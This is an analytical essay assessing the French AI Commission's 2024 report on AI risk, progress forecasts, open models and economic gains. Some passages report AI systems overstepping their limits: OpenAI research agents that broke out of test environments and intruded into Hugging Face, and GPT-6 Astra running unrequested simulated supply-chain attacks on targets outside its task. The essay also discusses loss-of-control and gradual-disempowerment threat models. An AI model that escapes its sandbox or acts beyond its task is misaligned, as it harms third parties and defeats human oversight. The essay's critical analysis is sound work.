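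The incident is hardest to reconcile with the Commission's reliance on vigilance. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in that time OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, noted that OpenAI discovered its responsibility only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. The danger became visible in time, but the people best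 placed to see it did not respond soon enough, even though their company had every reason to look.

Outsiders can check only part of this account. As Fortune reports, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The weeks in which the behaviour emerged and the company missed the warnings fall largely outside that period, so the public depends mostly on what OpenAI has chosen to disclose about those weeks.

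The incident was far from an existential catastrophe. People were slow to notice what the agents were doing, but they could still cut off access by revoking credentials. A machine that threatened humanity's survival would have to resist such measures, and it would need abilities well beyond breaking into computers. OpenAI also argues in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement about a hypothetical case, but it is a reason not to assume that an ordinary chatbot would behave the same way. It is less reassuring about research models, since laboratories often run their most capable systems internally before releasing them.

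One could also read the incident as support for the Commission's comparison with railways, since a serious failure occurred without putting humanity at risk and the engineers set about fixing the cause. OpenAI has promised stronger security for its research systems, closer monitoring of its models' reasoning and a better process for responding to incidents. AI may become safe this way if its failures remain small enough to learn from. That depends partly on how much more capable the systems become between failures.

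## The forecast that machines will overtake humans gradually

Section 1.12 of the report, which is less than two pages long, is the closest the French Artificial Intelligence Commission came to discussing the machines that worried the signatories of the extinction statement. In it, the Commission answered "yes" to preparing for an AI smarter than people. The Commission expected machines to overtake people gradually, at an uncertain date, and wanted people to act together to limit the risks and reap the benefits.

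### What the Commission expected

The Commission expected rapid and far-reaching advances over the following months, years and decades. It thought models would learn to get facts right, reason, do mathematics and understand the physical world, and that they would generate accurate speech and video in any language. By the end of the decade, AI would probably be helping people continuously with every task, at home and at work, perhaps through personal assistants that took over tedious jobs and helped their users make decisions. These assistants would improve gradually, and more natural ways of using them would replace the screen and keyboard.

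The Commission expected robots to take longer. It predicted "giant leaps" in robotics but no mass use in the near future, because the three-dimensional world is complicated and society is slow to change. Its example was the self-driving car, which always seems to be a few years away. It also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that the hardest things in robotics are often the easiest for people, which is now called Moravec's paradox. A computer can beat anyone at chess, for example, but putting the pieces back in the box is hard for a robot. A machine's skill at tasks people find difficult is therefore a poor guide to its skill at tasks they find easy.

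The Commission noted that some people call the overtaking of humans "general artificial intelligence", a notion it described as much debated. It forecast that, "in all likelihood", AI systems would improve gradually and their superiority would not be sudden.

The Commission gave no argument for its forecast that machines will overtake humans gradually. The causes of progress it listed were more data from sensors in cars, satellites and the oceans, cheaper computing power, and a mixture of machine learning with the older approach in which people write the rules. These are reasons to expect improvement, but they don't show that it will come in small steps. In its introduction, the Commission had written that disruptive innovation generally surprises us, because it arises where research fields and business models meet unexpectedly. It also left open whether the next wave would extend generative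 AI or break with it, and a breakthrough could make progress sudden.

### The bad future in section 1.12

The Commission wrote that the benefits of AI would not come on their own, and that "a dystopian future" was possible. In that future, information bubbles and attempts to influence people's thinking weaken democracy. Many workers find themselves out of place as machines become more competent. A few players hold the most advanced technology, which alters France's sovereignty and absorbs most of the value the economy produces.

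The bad outcome the Commission described includes neither extinction nor machines that people can't correct. Some people or companies gain power and others lose it, but somebody is always in charge. That is a strange omission in a section about machines smarter than us. The Commission predicted the same thing as the worried researchers, but nearly all of the bad outcome it described could happen with machines that did exactly what their owners wanted.

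The gradual forecast may explain the gap. The Commission never spelled out the inference, but it is roughly that if machines improve a little at a time, people will notice each change, see what goes wrong and adjust. Evaluation, regulation and training would then be enough, and nobody would need a separate plan for losing control of the machines.

The argument from gradual progress has considerable merit. Engineers can test each version of a system before they build the next, and a failure in a weak system can warn them about a stronger one. A sudden jump would take away both advantages. But the argument also requires that the steps come slowly enough for people to respond, and that people want to respond.

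### How the predictions have fared

The predictions about ability have held up well. In April 2026 OPECST, parliament's technology office, held a hearing on the direction of AI. Its chair, Senator Stéphane Piednoir, said some developments were arriving faster than the office had imagined (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 222*, 2026). Patrick Pérez, who runs the French AI laboratory Kyutai, told members that language models had gone from primary-school to university level in some fields in a single year, and that they had taken part in mathematical Olympiads and could assist with advanced research. He credited techniques that let a model work on a hard question for longer and break it into simpler ones, along with access to outside tools such as calculators and other programs.

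Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher on the office's scientific council, said at the same hearing that these models create only a sort of illusion of reasoning. Whether he is right matters more for predicting where the models will fail than for judging how much damage they could do.

Results on mathematicians' own test problems largely agree with Pérez. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems from the research group Epoch AI, and its fourth tier is the hardest. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, from September 2026, the best model solved about 5% of that tier when the tier launched in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6%. Epoch AI corrected and shortened the set between the two tests, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but these changes can hardly account for most of the rise.

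On robotics, too, the Commission's caution looks sound so far. Chatila told OPECST that attempts to run robots with language models were probably still at an early stage. One reason, according to Jean Ponce, a professor at the École normale supérieure, is that a program that identifies a cow with 90% confidence may be good enough on a screen, but a robot that is wrong one time in ten will break itself or hurt somebody.

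The pace of progress has been harder to predict. Alexandre Sabatou, a member of parliament who helped write the office's 2024 report on AI, recalled two forecasts from its hearings. Yann LeCun, a member of the Commission, had expected much smaller advances in the years ahead, and said that anyone who keeps digging eventually hits a layer of granite. Yoshua Bengio had thought that general AI might arrive very soon. Neither has been proved right, since general AI remains in dispute and progress has not hit the barrier LeCun predicted.

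The research organisation METR has tried to measure the pace. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put this length at three and a half minutes for GPT-4, the pause letter's limit, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It estimated that the length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires a model to succeed 80% of the time.

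These numbers are based on a 50% success rate, which would be too low for a worker to keep a job, and real assignments are messier than test ones. METR also warned in May that its current tasks do not give reliable results beyond 16 hours, and the best model had already reached at least that. The measure, which had worked well for weaker models, therefore became unreliable just as its results became more worrying. To detect danger early, evaluators will need to prepare harder tests in advance, but long tasks are expensive to write and to time.

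### Gradual but fast

On this evidence, the Commission was probably right that improvement would be gradual, and no machine overtook humanity overnight. But "gradual" describes the size of the steps, and a government preparing for them also needs to know how quickly they will come.

Suppose today's best system can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and this length doubles every *d* months. After *t* months, the length will be 2 to the power of *t/d* hours. The table compares a doubling time of four months with one of two years.

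| Time from now | Doubling every four months | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 year | 8 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 2 hours |
| 3 years | 512 hours | 2.8 hours |

Progress is gradual in both columns. In the faster one, each system is only twice as good as the one four months before it, but within three years the tasks grow from an hour to about three months of full-time work. A government that took two years to pass a law would write it for systems that could manage an hour of work and apply it to systems that could manage more than a week. If the danger began at 512 hours, systems a year earlier would be at an eighth of that level, and a minister could reasonably think there was plenty of time left.

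The Commission wanted the government to review its measures every year, or twice a year if innovation remained very fast. If AI ability doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold between yearly reviews and nearly threefold between half-yearly ones. Frequent reviews are therefore sensible, provided the government can act on what it learns from each one before the next.

Steady improvement can also produce a sudden change in what a system can do. For example, an attack on a computer network might require ten steps in a row, each of which must succeed. A system that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete the attack about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete the attack about 90% of the time. Someone who tested the steps one by one would see only a modest gain, even though the system had become far more likely to complete the attack. Real attackers can retry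 a failed step, so these numbers are only an illustration.

The doubling time also need not stay the same. If AI does a growing share of AI research, better systems could help build their successors faster, and those successors could speed up the research further. Researchers call the extreme version of this an intelligence explosion. It is the main reason to expect gradual progress to become sudden, and the Commission did not mention it in section 1.12.

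Part of the loop already exists. Pérez told OPECST that AI researchers were among those using the new coding agents, which he thought significant, and that AI systems now produce training data for other AI systems. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, which is a reason for some caution about the figure. The same month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry.

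Others see no intelligence explosion. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, also from September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In July, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had first worked on those questions rejected both results. Epoch AI's index of overall ability has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, without speeding up.

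Both sides' measurements could be correct. Research depends on good ideas and on experiments that use scarce computing power, so automating the coding might not change the overall pace much. That would be consistent with the Commission's forecast. But if AI also began to supply the good ideas, the steady trend of the past two years would be a poor guide to the next two.

### The case for slow change

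Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think that the pace of progress in the laboratory is a poor guide to how quickly AI will change the world. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades, with people in control throughout. On their account, after a method is invented, companies still have to turn it into products, customers have to adopt them, and organisations have to rearrange their work before much changes. This is especially slow where mistakes can do serious harm, as in a hospital, because people want proof that the system is reliable.

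Narayanan and Kapoor also question the reasoning that a machine far more intelligent than people will take over. People use tools, including AI, so such a machine should be compared with people using those tools. Power also depends on money, permission and access, which intelligence alone doesn't provide. They want governments to make society more resilient to failures and attacks instead of building policy around a superintelligence that might never exist.

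The Commission had used some of the same history. It pointed out that mechanical spinning raised productivity only after the textile industry reorganised around large mills, and that electricity helped factories only after they reorganised too. It wrote that skills and organisations "necessarily" move more slowly than experiments with AI. This is a better argument for expecting time to adapt than anything in section 1.12, but the Commission unfortunately left it in a chapter on dialogue between employers and workers.

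The argument that slow adoption limits AI's effects works well for jobs, hospitals and public services, but less well for harm that doesn't depend on adoption. For example, the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in had no outside customers. A cautious hospital manager slows the use of AI in hospitals but has no effect on an internal research system or a criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI too, for instance to find and repair flaws before anybody exploits them. That should help a great deal, although organisations still install repairs at their usual speed.

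### Losing influence step by step

A different worry about slow adoption is that people might hand over control to machines without a conflict. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that step-by-step progress could itself lead to an existential catastrophe, even without a hostile machine or a single great breakthrough. The paper appeared ten months after the Commission's report and relies on almost the same forecast that the Commission found reassuring.

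The argument starts from the reasons institutions serve people at all. A company needs workers and customers, a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. Because of this dependence, those who run institutions have to give some weight to what people want. If AI takes over more of this work, institutions will depend on people less, and people will lose a form of influence they rarely had to think about.

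Competition makes this difficult to stop. A company that keeps people in jobs that machines do more cheaply will lose business to one that doesn't, and governments may likewise fear falling behind their rivals. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. Companies that need few workers might use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour automation, while citizens with less income and no power to strike would struggle to oppose them. The result could be an existential catastrophe even though people would survive it.

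*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns this scenario into a flowchart. More capable AI leads to wider use, which pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford necessities. Many systems contribute and nobody intends the result, so testing one model at a time would not reveal it. Most of the protection would have to come later, from how society introduces AI and makes sure people's needs are met.

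All of this resembles the bad future the Commission itself described, with displaced workers, weakened democracy and a small group of owners. The Commission listed these harms separately and did not ask whether they might make one another worse, or whether people could lose the power to reverse them. If it had, it might have found an existential risk among the social problems it took most seriously. To the Commission's credit, training workers and keeping technology out of too few hands would help against gradual disempowerment, whether or not the Commission had that danger in mind.

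*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people were still doing essential work, institutions would still need them. People who lost their jobs would also keep their votes, and could elect a government that taxed the machines' owners and shared out the money.

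Much therefore depends on whether people can keep political power once they are no longer economically useful. Countries rich in oil offer a rough comparison, since a government that lives on oil revenue needs its taxpayers less. Several such governments have ignored their citizens for decades, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. This suggests people could keep their influence if they secured it early. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that the outcome is inevitable, but they think preventing it would take new research, international coordination and extensive regulation. Gradual change would give people time for these measures, but each step would look like a cheaper service or a better assistant, and it is hard to say which step should cause alarm.

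### The charge that the Commission anticipated nothing

In *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), a critical review of the report, volunteers of the campaign group Pause IA accused the Commission of anticipating nothing. Taken literally, the charge is wrong, because the Commission predicted advances in reasoning, mathematics and personal assistants, and within about two years it had proved broadly right about the first two. It also asked for "ongoing and ambitious forward-looking work" on AI so that France could prepare for its effects.

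A narrower criticism is fair. The Commission foresaw what machines would be able to do, but it did not work out what might follow if they did it better than people. It offered no scenario in which machines overtook people within a few years, and no sign that a government could use to detect this. It described its action plan as "the first few miles of the road ahead", and left the rest to "continuous anticipation and preparation" by others. At the hearing two years later, Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the French national institute for digital research, told OPECST that AI agents raised many questions about cybersecurity, regulation and loss of control. In section 1.12 the Commission expected assistants to help people with every task, but it did not ask what would happen if one stopped following instructions.

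## The risks the report put ahead of extinction

Most of the dangers the French Artificial Intelligence Commission discussed in section 1.2 already existed in March 2024 and did not require a machine smarter than people. The Commission sorted them into three categories. Risks of imperfection arise because AI systems work with probabilities and so are sometimes wrong. Risks of malicious use come from people who want to do harm. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI and affect society as a whole, "and even" humanity.

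### What belongs in each category

The Commission printed a table of the risks of generative AI, with these entries:

| Imperfection | Malicious use | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and stereotypes | Cybercrime | Concentration of power |
| Breaches of privacy and confidentiality | Cyberterrorism | Disruption of the labour market |
| Illegal or harmful content | Biosecurity | Loss of cultural, linguistic and normative diversity |
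| Violation of intellectual property | Mass surveillance | Electricity use and greenhouse gases |
| Misinformation | Disinformation | Systemic accident |
| Accidents | | Critical emergent behaviour |

Misinformation is unintentionally false information, such as facts a chatbot invents, while disinformation is deliberate. Varoquaux, a researcher who had sat on the Commission, presented a shorter version of the table at a conference in Shanghai (*AI impact, futures stakes, and governance*, 2024). He dropped disinformation and both kinds of accident, but kept critical emergent behaviour.

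The first two headings group harms by how they start and the third by how far they reach, so some dangers fit under more than one. If a very capable system had learned the wrong goal, that would be an imperfection at first but could become a systemic risk. The Commission discussed extinction only among the systemic risks, alongside jobs and concentrated power. It thought technical progress would remove some imperfections and that others would have no significant impact. A wrong goal, however, would matter more as the system became more capable.

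Mass surveillance is also an odd fit for the malicious use category, since the accompanying text mentions only criminals, and governments and employers have far more opportunity to watch people. The Commission discussed surveillance by employers in its chapter on working life, citing the €32 million fine that the CNIL, France's data protection authority, had imposed on Amazon for monitoring employees so closely that it measured pauses of a few seconds in their scanning.

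### Which risks mattered most

The Commission did not score or rank the risks, so readers have to infer its priorities from the space it gave each one. Concentration of power has a three-page chapter in the first part, a section in the action plan and several paragraphs in the executive summary. Artists, the quality of information, dependence on foreign AI and the environment each have a two-page chapter. Biological weapons get one sentence in section 1.2 and another in the chapter on open models.

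The Commission also used stronger language about concentration of power than about extinction. It called market domination by a few players "a major risk" and wanted "a determined response" to the concentration of advanced AI, while it asked for vigilance about extinction. Varoquaux set similar priorities in Shanghai, where he gave separate slides to misinformation, privacy, bias, electricity use and concentration of power, but none to biological weapons or emergent behaviour.

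The report's wording, its recommendations and the space it gives each risk all suggest that the Commission put concentration of power first, well ahead of weapons and extinction. Length alone is an imperfect measure of concern, because a grave risk can take little space to describe. The Commission also built the first part of the report around questions a citizen might ask, and citizens are more likely to worry about their work than about pathogens.

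### Concentration of power

Generative AI depends on a chain of suppliers. A company that offers a chatbot needs a model, the model's developer needs data and computing power, and the data centres need specialised chips. The Commission found American companies dominant at each of these stages:

| Stage | Position in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Design of graphics processors, the main chips for AI | One American company had 80% of the world market |
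| Data centres | Three American companies had two-thirds of the world market |
| Cloud services in France | Three American companies took 80% of the growth in spending |
| Foundation models, which others adapt to many tasks | Twelve companies made the 30 most accurate; most were American and three were European |

The companies that dominated French cloud spending were also combining their services with American generative AI tools. A customer who already rents computers from one of them has a reason to use its AI too, which makes it harder for a newcomer to win that customer.

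The Commission thought AI might replace the smartphone and the social network as the main platform on which others build their services. It wrote that each change of platform "reshuffled" the deck. IBM dominated when computers filled a room, but lost its central place to the makers of personal computers. This example is more encouraging than the Commission's general argument, because it shows that a new technology can unseat a dominant company. The Commission feared that AI would be different because the companies that had grown dominant over many years after the internet boom already held that position when the AI boom began, and could discourage challengers from the start.

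The figures support this fear for chips and data centres more than for models. Twelve companies share the top 30 places, which is not close to a monopoly. The Commission wrote that OpenAI's lead had not proved "irrecoverable", and that many models should match or pass GPT-4 during 2024. A developer can catch up with a rival's model within a year or so, but it may still have to buy the same chips from the same supplier.

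The Commission wanted the European Union to use its Digital Markets Act, a law that restrains the largest online platforms, and perhaps to extend it to AI. It also proposed that competition authorities consider the market share a company could hold in the future and who might still be able to enter the market, as well as the company's current share. Public investment and support for open models would help newcomers.

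These measures address two complaints that the Commission often combined, that a few companies control AI and that those companies are foreign. It wrote that control by a handful of companies could not be good, "even more so when none of them is European". A French giant would address the second complaint but could make the first worse. Varoquaux described another kind of concentration when he wrote that automation "centralizes choices". If a thousand recruiters use the same program to select candidates, one company's design replaces a thousand separate judgements, whatever the company's nationality. He also thought concentration would worsen misinformation, bias and the loss of privacy.

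All of this depends on the state being able to make companies obey, and the Commission was not confident that it could. It wrote that in AI "public power appears largely outmatched", which limits a country's ability to make choices in line with its own values. The Commission treated this as a reason to invest quickly.

### Unreliable news and biased decisions

The Commission placed information "at the heart of democracy", and devoted most of its chapter on information to the news business. Websites were already publishing unreliable AI-written articles under names chosen to sound like newspapers. Other programs copied professional articles without credit or payment. If this drove serious publishers out of business, AI developers would lose some of their reliable training text and might use more posts from social networks or fake news sites. Their models would then write worse articles, which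 would compete with the remaining publishers' work.

Only the largest publishers can protect themselves by suing AI companies, as the New York Times did, or selling them their archives. The Commission therefore expected that people who pay would get good information and everyone else would get mediocre information. It also feared that personal AI assistants would shut people into separate information bubbles.

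One remedy for disinformation is to label AI-generated content. The Commission cited research showing that readers find labelled content less credible, and added that some AI-generated content is true and some false content is made by people. A label could therefore discredit an accurate article, and it would do nothing about a lie that a person wrote. The chapter ends by calling for "collective investment" in detecting fakes, tracing where information comes from and enforcing copyright. It has no numbered recommendation of its own, which is a modest response to a threat to democracy. It also says little about whether deliberate falsehoods change what people believe, although the seriousness of disinformation depends heavily on this.

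The Commission expected some faults, including bias, to remain despite technical progress, "notably when training data is biased or false". For example, a recruitment program trained on a company's past decisions can learn to prefer men if those decisions favoured them, even if nobody intends it to. Varoquaux mentioned the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to officials wrongly suspecting families of fraud. He described bias as a shortcoming that does not bother everyone, which helps explain why it persists. Customers complain about obvious errors, such as a picture of a car with no doors, but people whom a biased system treats well may never notice the bias.

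The Commission wanted careful evaluation and supervision of AI in sensitive areas such as healthcare and law enforcement. It cited as a model the draft European AI Act, which imposed strict obligations on recruitment systems and left the final decision to a person. It also cited New York, which had required bias audits of recruitment tools since July 2023. An advantage of these remedies is that they test for a harm people already know how to recognise.

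### Artists and the French language

The Commission accepted the word "existential" without reservation only for artists. It wrote that AI posed "an existential challenge" to many authors, translators, actors and other creators, who might lose work or be replaced. It was particularly concerned about the small extra jobs that support people early in their careers. For example, an illustrator who lives on simple commissions while learning the trade might lose those customers to AI.

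The Commission's concern for artists was money and consent, since developers had trained models on protected works whose creators might then have to compete with the models' output. It did not think AI threatened creativity itself. Artists had long adopted new techniques, and it hoped an abundance of machine-made work would make human work more distinctive. It wanted developers to disclose their training data, as the AI Act would require, and it wanted clear standards that let creators enforce the clause allowing them to opt their work out of training.

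Protecting artists conflicts to some extent with another of the Commission's aims, getting French culture into AI models, because models learn less of it as creators withdraw more French books and films. The Commission acknowledged in its introduction that protecting cultural works supports the industry but also limits the presence of French in AI models. As a compromise, it proposed a technical infrastructure that would make cultural data available for training while respecting intellectual property.

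The report used the first aeroplane flight to show why a model's culture matters. Asked who made that flight, a French person will name Clément Ader, according to the Commission, while an American and ChatGPT will name the Wright brothers. France doesn't need its own multiplication table, because the table is the same for everyone, but AI models absorb assumptions from their training data. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, 93% of that data came from English-language texts.

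The general point is sound, but the Wright brothers are a poor example, because most historians of aviation would give the same answer. A model might give it because the evidence supports it. Better examples would be matters of taste, manners or law, where people in different countries reasonably disagree. The Commission concluded that France should use foreign AI while helping to build its own, with public support for less profitable work such as adapting models to rare languages.

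### Biological weapons

The Commission was much less worried about weapons. It wrote that generative AI did not appear to make "physical, chemical or biological weapons any easier" to produce than an online search did. As evidence, it cited *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the American research organisation RAND.

The study was a red-team exercise, in which researchers play attackers. Teams tried to plan a large biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task. This was a good comparison for measuring what researchers call uplift, the extra ability to do harm that AI gives people, because anyone can already use the internet.

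According to RAND, the existing generation of language models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. The technology site DailyAI reports that teams with a model wrote slightly less viable plans than teams without one, and that no team produced a workable plan.

This is useful evidence against the claim that the chatbots of the time had already given would-be attackers a large advantage, but weaker evidence that they gave none. If a team without AI had a 5% chance of producing a workable plan, and AI doubled this to 10%, an experiment with ten teams in each condition would still have about a 21% chance (0.95¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰) of producing no workable plans at all. Judging how viable each plan is gives researchers more information than counting successes, but variation between people can still hide a small effect. Mouton and colleagues wanted future tests to include more models and more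 researchers, and to remove unhelpful sources of variation, to make the method more sensitive.

The Commission also applied the result too broadly, extending a study about planning biological attacks to the production of physical, chemical and biological weapons. AI might help less with production than with planning, because laboratory work requires skills that writing a plan does not, but the study could not show this. It also could not show anything about later models. Christopher Mouton himself said, as quoted by DailyAI, that the failure of current models to close the knowledge gap "doesn't preclude the possibility that they may be able to in the future".

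Later evidence on beginners has so far supported the Commission's position. In 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work, which is closer to production than writing a plan is. They found no significant difference between novices with and without language models in completing the full set of tasks. However, the models dated from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

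AI companies have become more worried about expert users. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a company's assessment of its own product. It doesn't contradict the trial, because a novice may fail for lack of practical skill, which a chatbot cannot easily supply, while a trained team may lack specialised knowledge or time.

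If Anthropic is right, the Commission's comparison with an online search no longer holds when experts use the strongest models. The danger then depends partly on whether the safeguards stay in place.

### Cybercrime

The Commission accepted that criminals had been quick to use generative AI, especially to make convincing forgeries. It compared these criminals to the robbers who began escaping in cars a century ago. But it saw nothing to suggest that AI would "permanently change the balance of power" between cybercriminals and defenders, provided the defenders could use AI too.

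This claim is only about the balance between attackers and defenders, which can stay the same even when attackers become much more dangerous, if defenders improve as quickly. In the Commission's comparison, the police could buy cars as well as the criminals.

AI's cyber abilities have grown quickly since then. OpenAI classifies its models by how much damage they could do, and in February 2026 it treated one as High for cybersecurity for the first time. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the next level, Critical, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. That is also a company's own judgement, but the UK AI Security Institute has since tested an early version of the model with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its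 victims through software or suppliers they trust, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%.

The attacks took place entirely in simulation. Nobody had asked for them, and their targets were outside the task the institute had set. A person could also exploit the same ability on purpose. The result is therefore as much about loss of control as about crime, and it does not fit well into the Commission's division between imperfection and malicious use.

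This makes the Commission's condition more important, though it doesn't prove that attackers are gaining on defenders. The condition also looks harder to meet than the comparison with police cars implies, because cyber defence falls to every company, hospital and town hall with a computer network, as well as to the police, and many of them have few specialists. In its executive summary, the Commission complained that French companies had adopted AI more slowly and less thoroughly than those in the United States, the United Kingdom or Scandinavia. If that is true, many French defenders will be late to use the tools that the argument requires.

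The word "permanently" also allows for a long period in which attackers have the advantage. Restoring the balance later would do little for a hospital that had to cancel operations during that period.

OpenAI tried to give defenders a head start. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's full cyber abilities, and OpenAI made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests. A company can impose these limits when the model runs on its own computers, but not once other people have a copy.

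### Open models

In section 1.9 of the report, the Commission considered whether AI should remain in the hands of a few players. It supported open models, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, use and modify. It noted that companies were becoming less open. Google researchers had published the 2017 paper on which today's generative models depend, and OpenAI had been founded to advance open research, yet neither company still published its models openly. In China, Alibaba still did, but Baidu had stopped. Meta and Mistral AI, which both had people on the Commission, opened their models in part.

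The Commission pointed out that openness comes in degrees. People could use GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, but they could download Meta's Llama 2 and use it commercially unless their own service had more than 700 million users. Even people who can download and run a model can't fully examine it without knowing what data and techniques its developer used.

The Commission then compared the risks of open and closed models. It concluded that open ones "do not pose any significant additional risk", for these reasons:

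1. No evidence suggested that open models were more dangerous for biological or cyber attacks.
2. People could get round some of the safeguards in closed models.
3. Open models made disinformation cheaper and non-consensual images easier to create, but models already in wide circulation could do both, so restricting new ones would not reduce the risk.

The first reason depends partly on the RAND study, which the Commission cited again. That study compared language models with the internet, not open models with closed ones. If neither kind helps an attacker, the difference between them hardly matters, so the inference was fair for the models of the time. It fails once a model does help an attacker. According to Anthropic's account of Mythos 5, safeguards are now needed to prevent such help. Anyone who has such a model's parameters could try to remove them.

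The second reason narrows the gap between open and closed models but doesn't eliminate it. When users get around a closed model's safeguards, its developer can fix the fault, block the users or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but can't recall the old one from people who want to keep it. A closed model's developer might also lose control of it if thieves steal its parameters, but an open model's developer gives up that control on release.

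Citing a published cost analysis, the Commission said that open models cut the cost of disinformation by 70%. It did not say whether this saving was over human writers, in which case closed models would provide it too, or over closed models, in which case open models would add a large risk. The Commission replied that the damage had already been done. This is right about a new model that is no more capable than those people already have, since withholding it would achieve very little. But the argument fails for a more capable model, because nobody yet has a copy, and if governments accepted it every time, each release would justify the next.

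The Commission made a stronger case for the benefits of open models. Independent researchers can test an open model without asking its developer's permission, and can report faults that the company missed or would rather not discuss. A hospital can adapt one to its own needs. Newcomers can build on one instead of training their own from scratch, which saves money and electricity. Countries that contribute more to open software create more start-ups, according to research the Commission cited. Open models also reduce the dominance of the few companies that most worried the Commission.

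Deciding whether to open a model therefore means weighing two of the risks in the Commission's table against each other. Opening it spreads power more widely but makes misuse harder to prevent, and closing it does the reverse. It is sensible to favour openness if one thinks, as the Commission did, that the concentration of power is the great danger and that AI adds little to what an attacker can find online. The view about attackers was reasonable in March 2024, but the assessments of Mythos 5 and Astra have made it much harder to apply to the most capable models.

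Governments need not oppose all open models. Most do not need Astra's abilities, and a small model that summarises documents in Breton is not dangerous. The case for caution applies to frontier models, where a mistake about uplift would be impossible to undo. Recommendation No. 4 asks for support for open AI and for outside experts able to inspect and evaluate it, but the Commission did not say that the evaluation should come before release. A powerful open model has to be evaluated first, because its developer cannot take it back once it is released. The order matters less for a closed model, which the developer can still withdraw.

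## The economic argument for moving fast

Evaluating a powerful model before its release takes time, and the French Artificial Intelligence Commission thought France had little to spare. Right after asking whether people should be afraid of AI, it asked whether AI would help them prosper, and answered "without doubt". From then on, the danger it mentioned most often was that France would have too little AI. In the executive summary, it warned that if France failed to act, it would forgo "major economic and social gains" and risk "a historic downgrade".

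The Commission never weighed these gains against the risk of extinction, but a government needs a stronger reason to go slowly if doing so is expensive. How much stronger depends on how large the gains are and whether caution would really forfeit them.

### The €420 billion estimate

The Commission used two earlier technologies as a guide. If AI did as much for productivity as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points a year from 2024. If it did as much as digital technology did in the United States around 2000, the rise would be 0.8 points.

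Three months later Philippe Aghion, the Commission's co-chair, and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France set out the figures behind this in *AI and Growth* (2024). American labour productivity grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2% a year from 1996 to 2007, an increase of 0.8 percentage points. In Europe it grew by 1.8% a year before the First World War and by 3.1% a year from 1921 to 1932, an increase of 1.3 points.

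The Commission added these numbers to the 1.35% annual growth it expected without AI and compounded the totals over ten years. It didn't state the starting GDP, but €2,700 billion, roughly French GDP at the time, reproduces its results.

| Extra growth a year | Total growth a year | GDP after ten years | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35% | 2,700 × 1.0135¹⁰ = €3,087 billion | |
| 0.8 points | 2.15% | 2,700 × 1.0215¹⁰ = €3,340 billion | €253 billion |
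| 1.3 points | 2.65% | 2,700 × 1.0265¹⁰ = €3,507 billion | €420 billion |

AI would therefore make the economy 8% to 14% larger in 2034 than it would otherwise be. The Commission's claim that growth "could double" holds only in the higher case. The Commission expected growth to return to its old rate once the whole economy had adopted AI, though GDP would stay higher.

The Commission seems to have revised its estimate late, perhaps lowering the top figure. Section 1.8 cites a "1.5-point annual gain" from section 1.3, which contains no such figure, and section 1.3 refers back to a gain of €500 billion that it never presented. The two missing figures are consistent with each other, since an extra 1.5 points a year would give about €490 billion.

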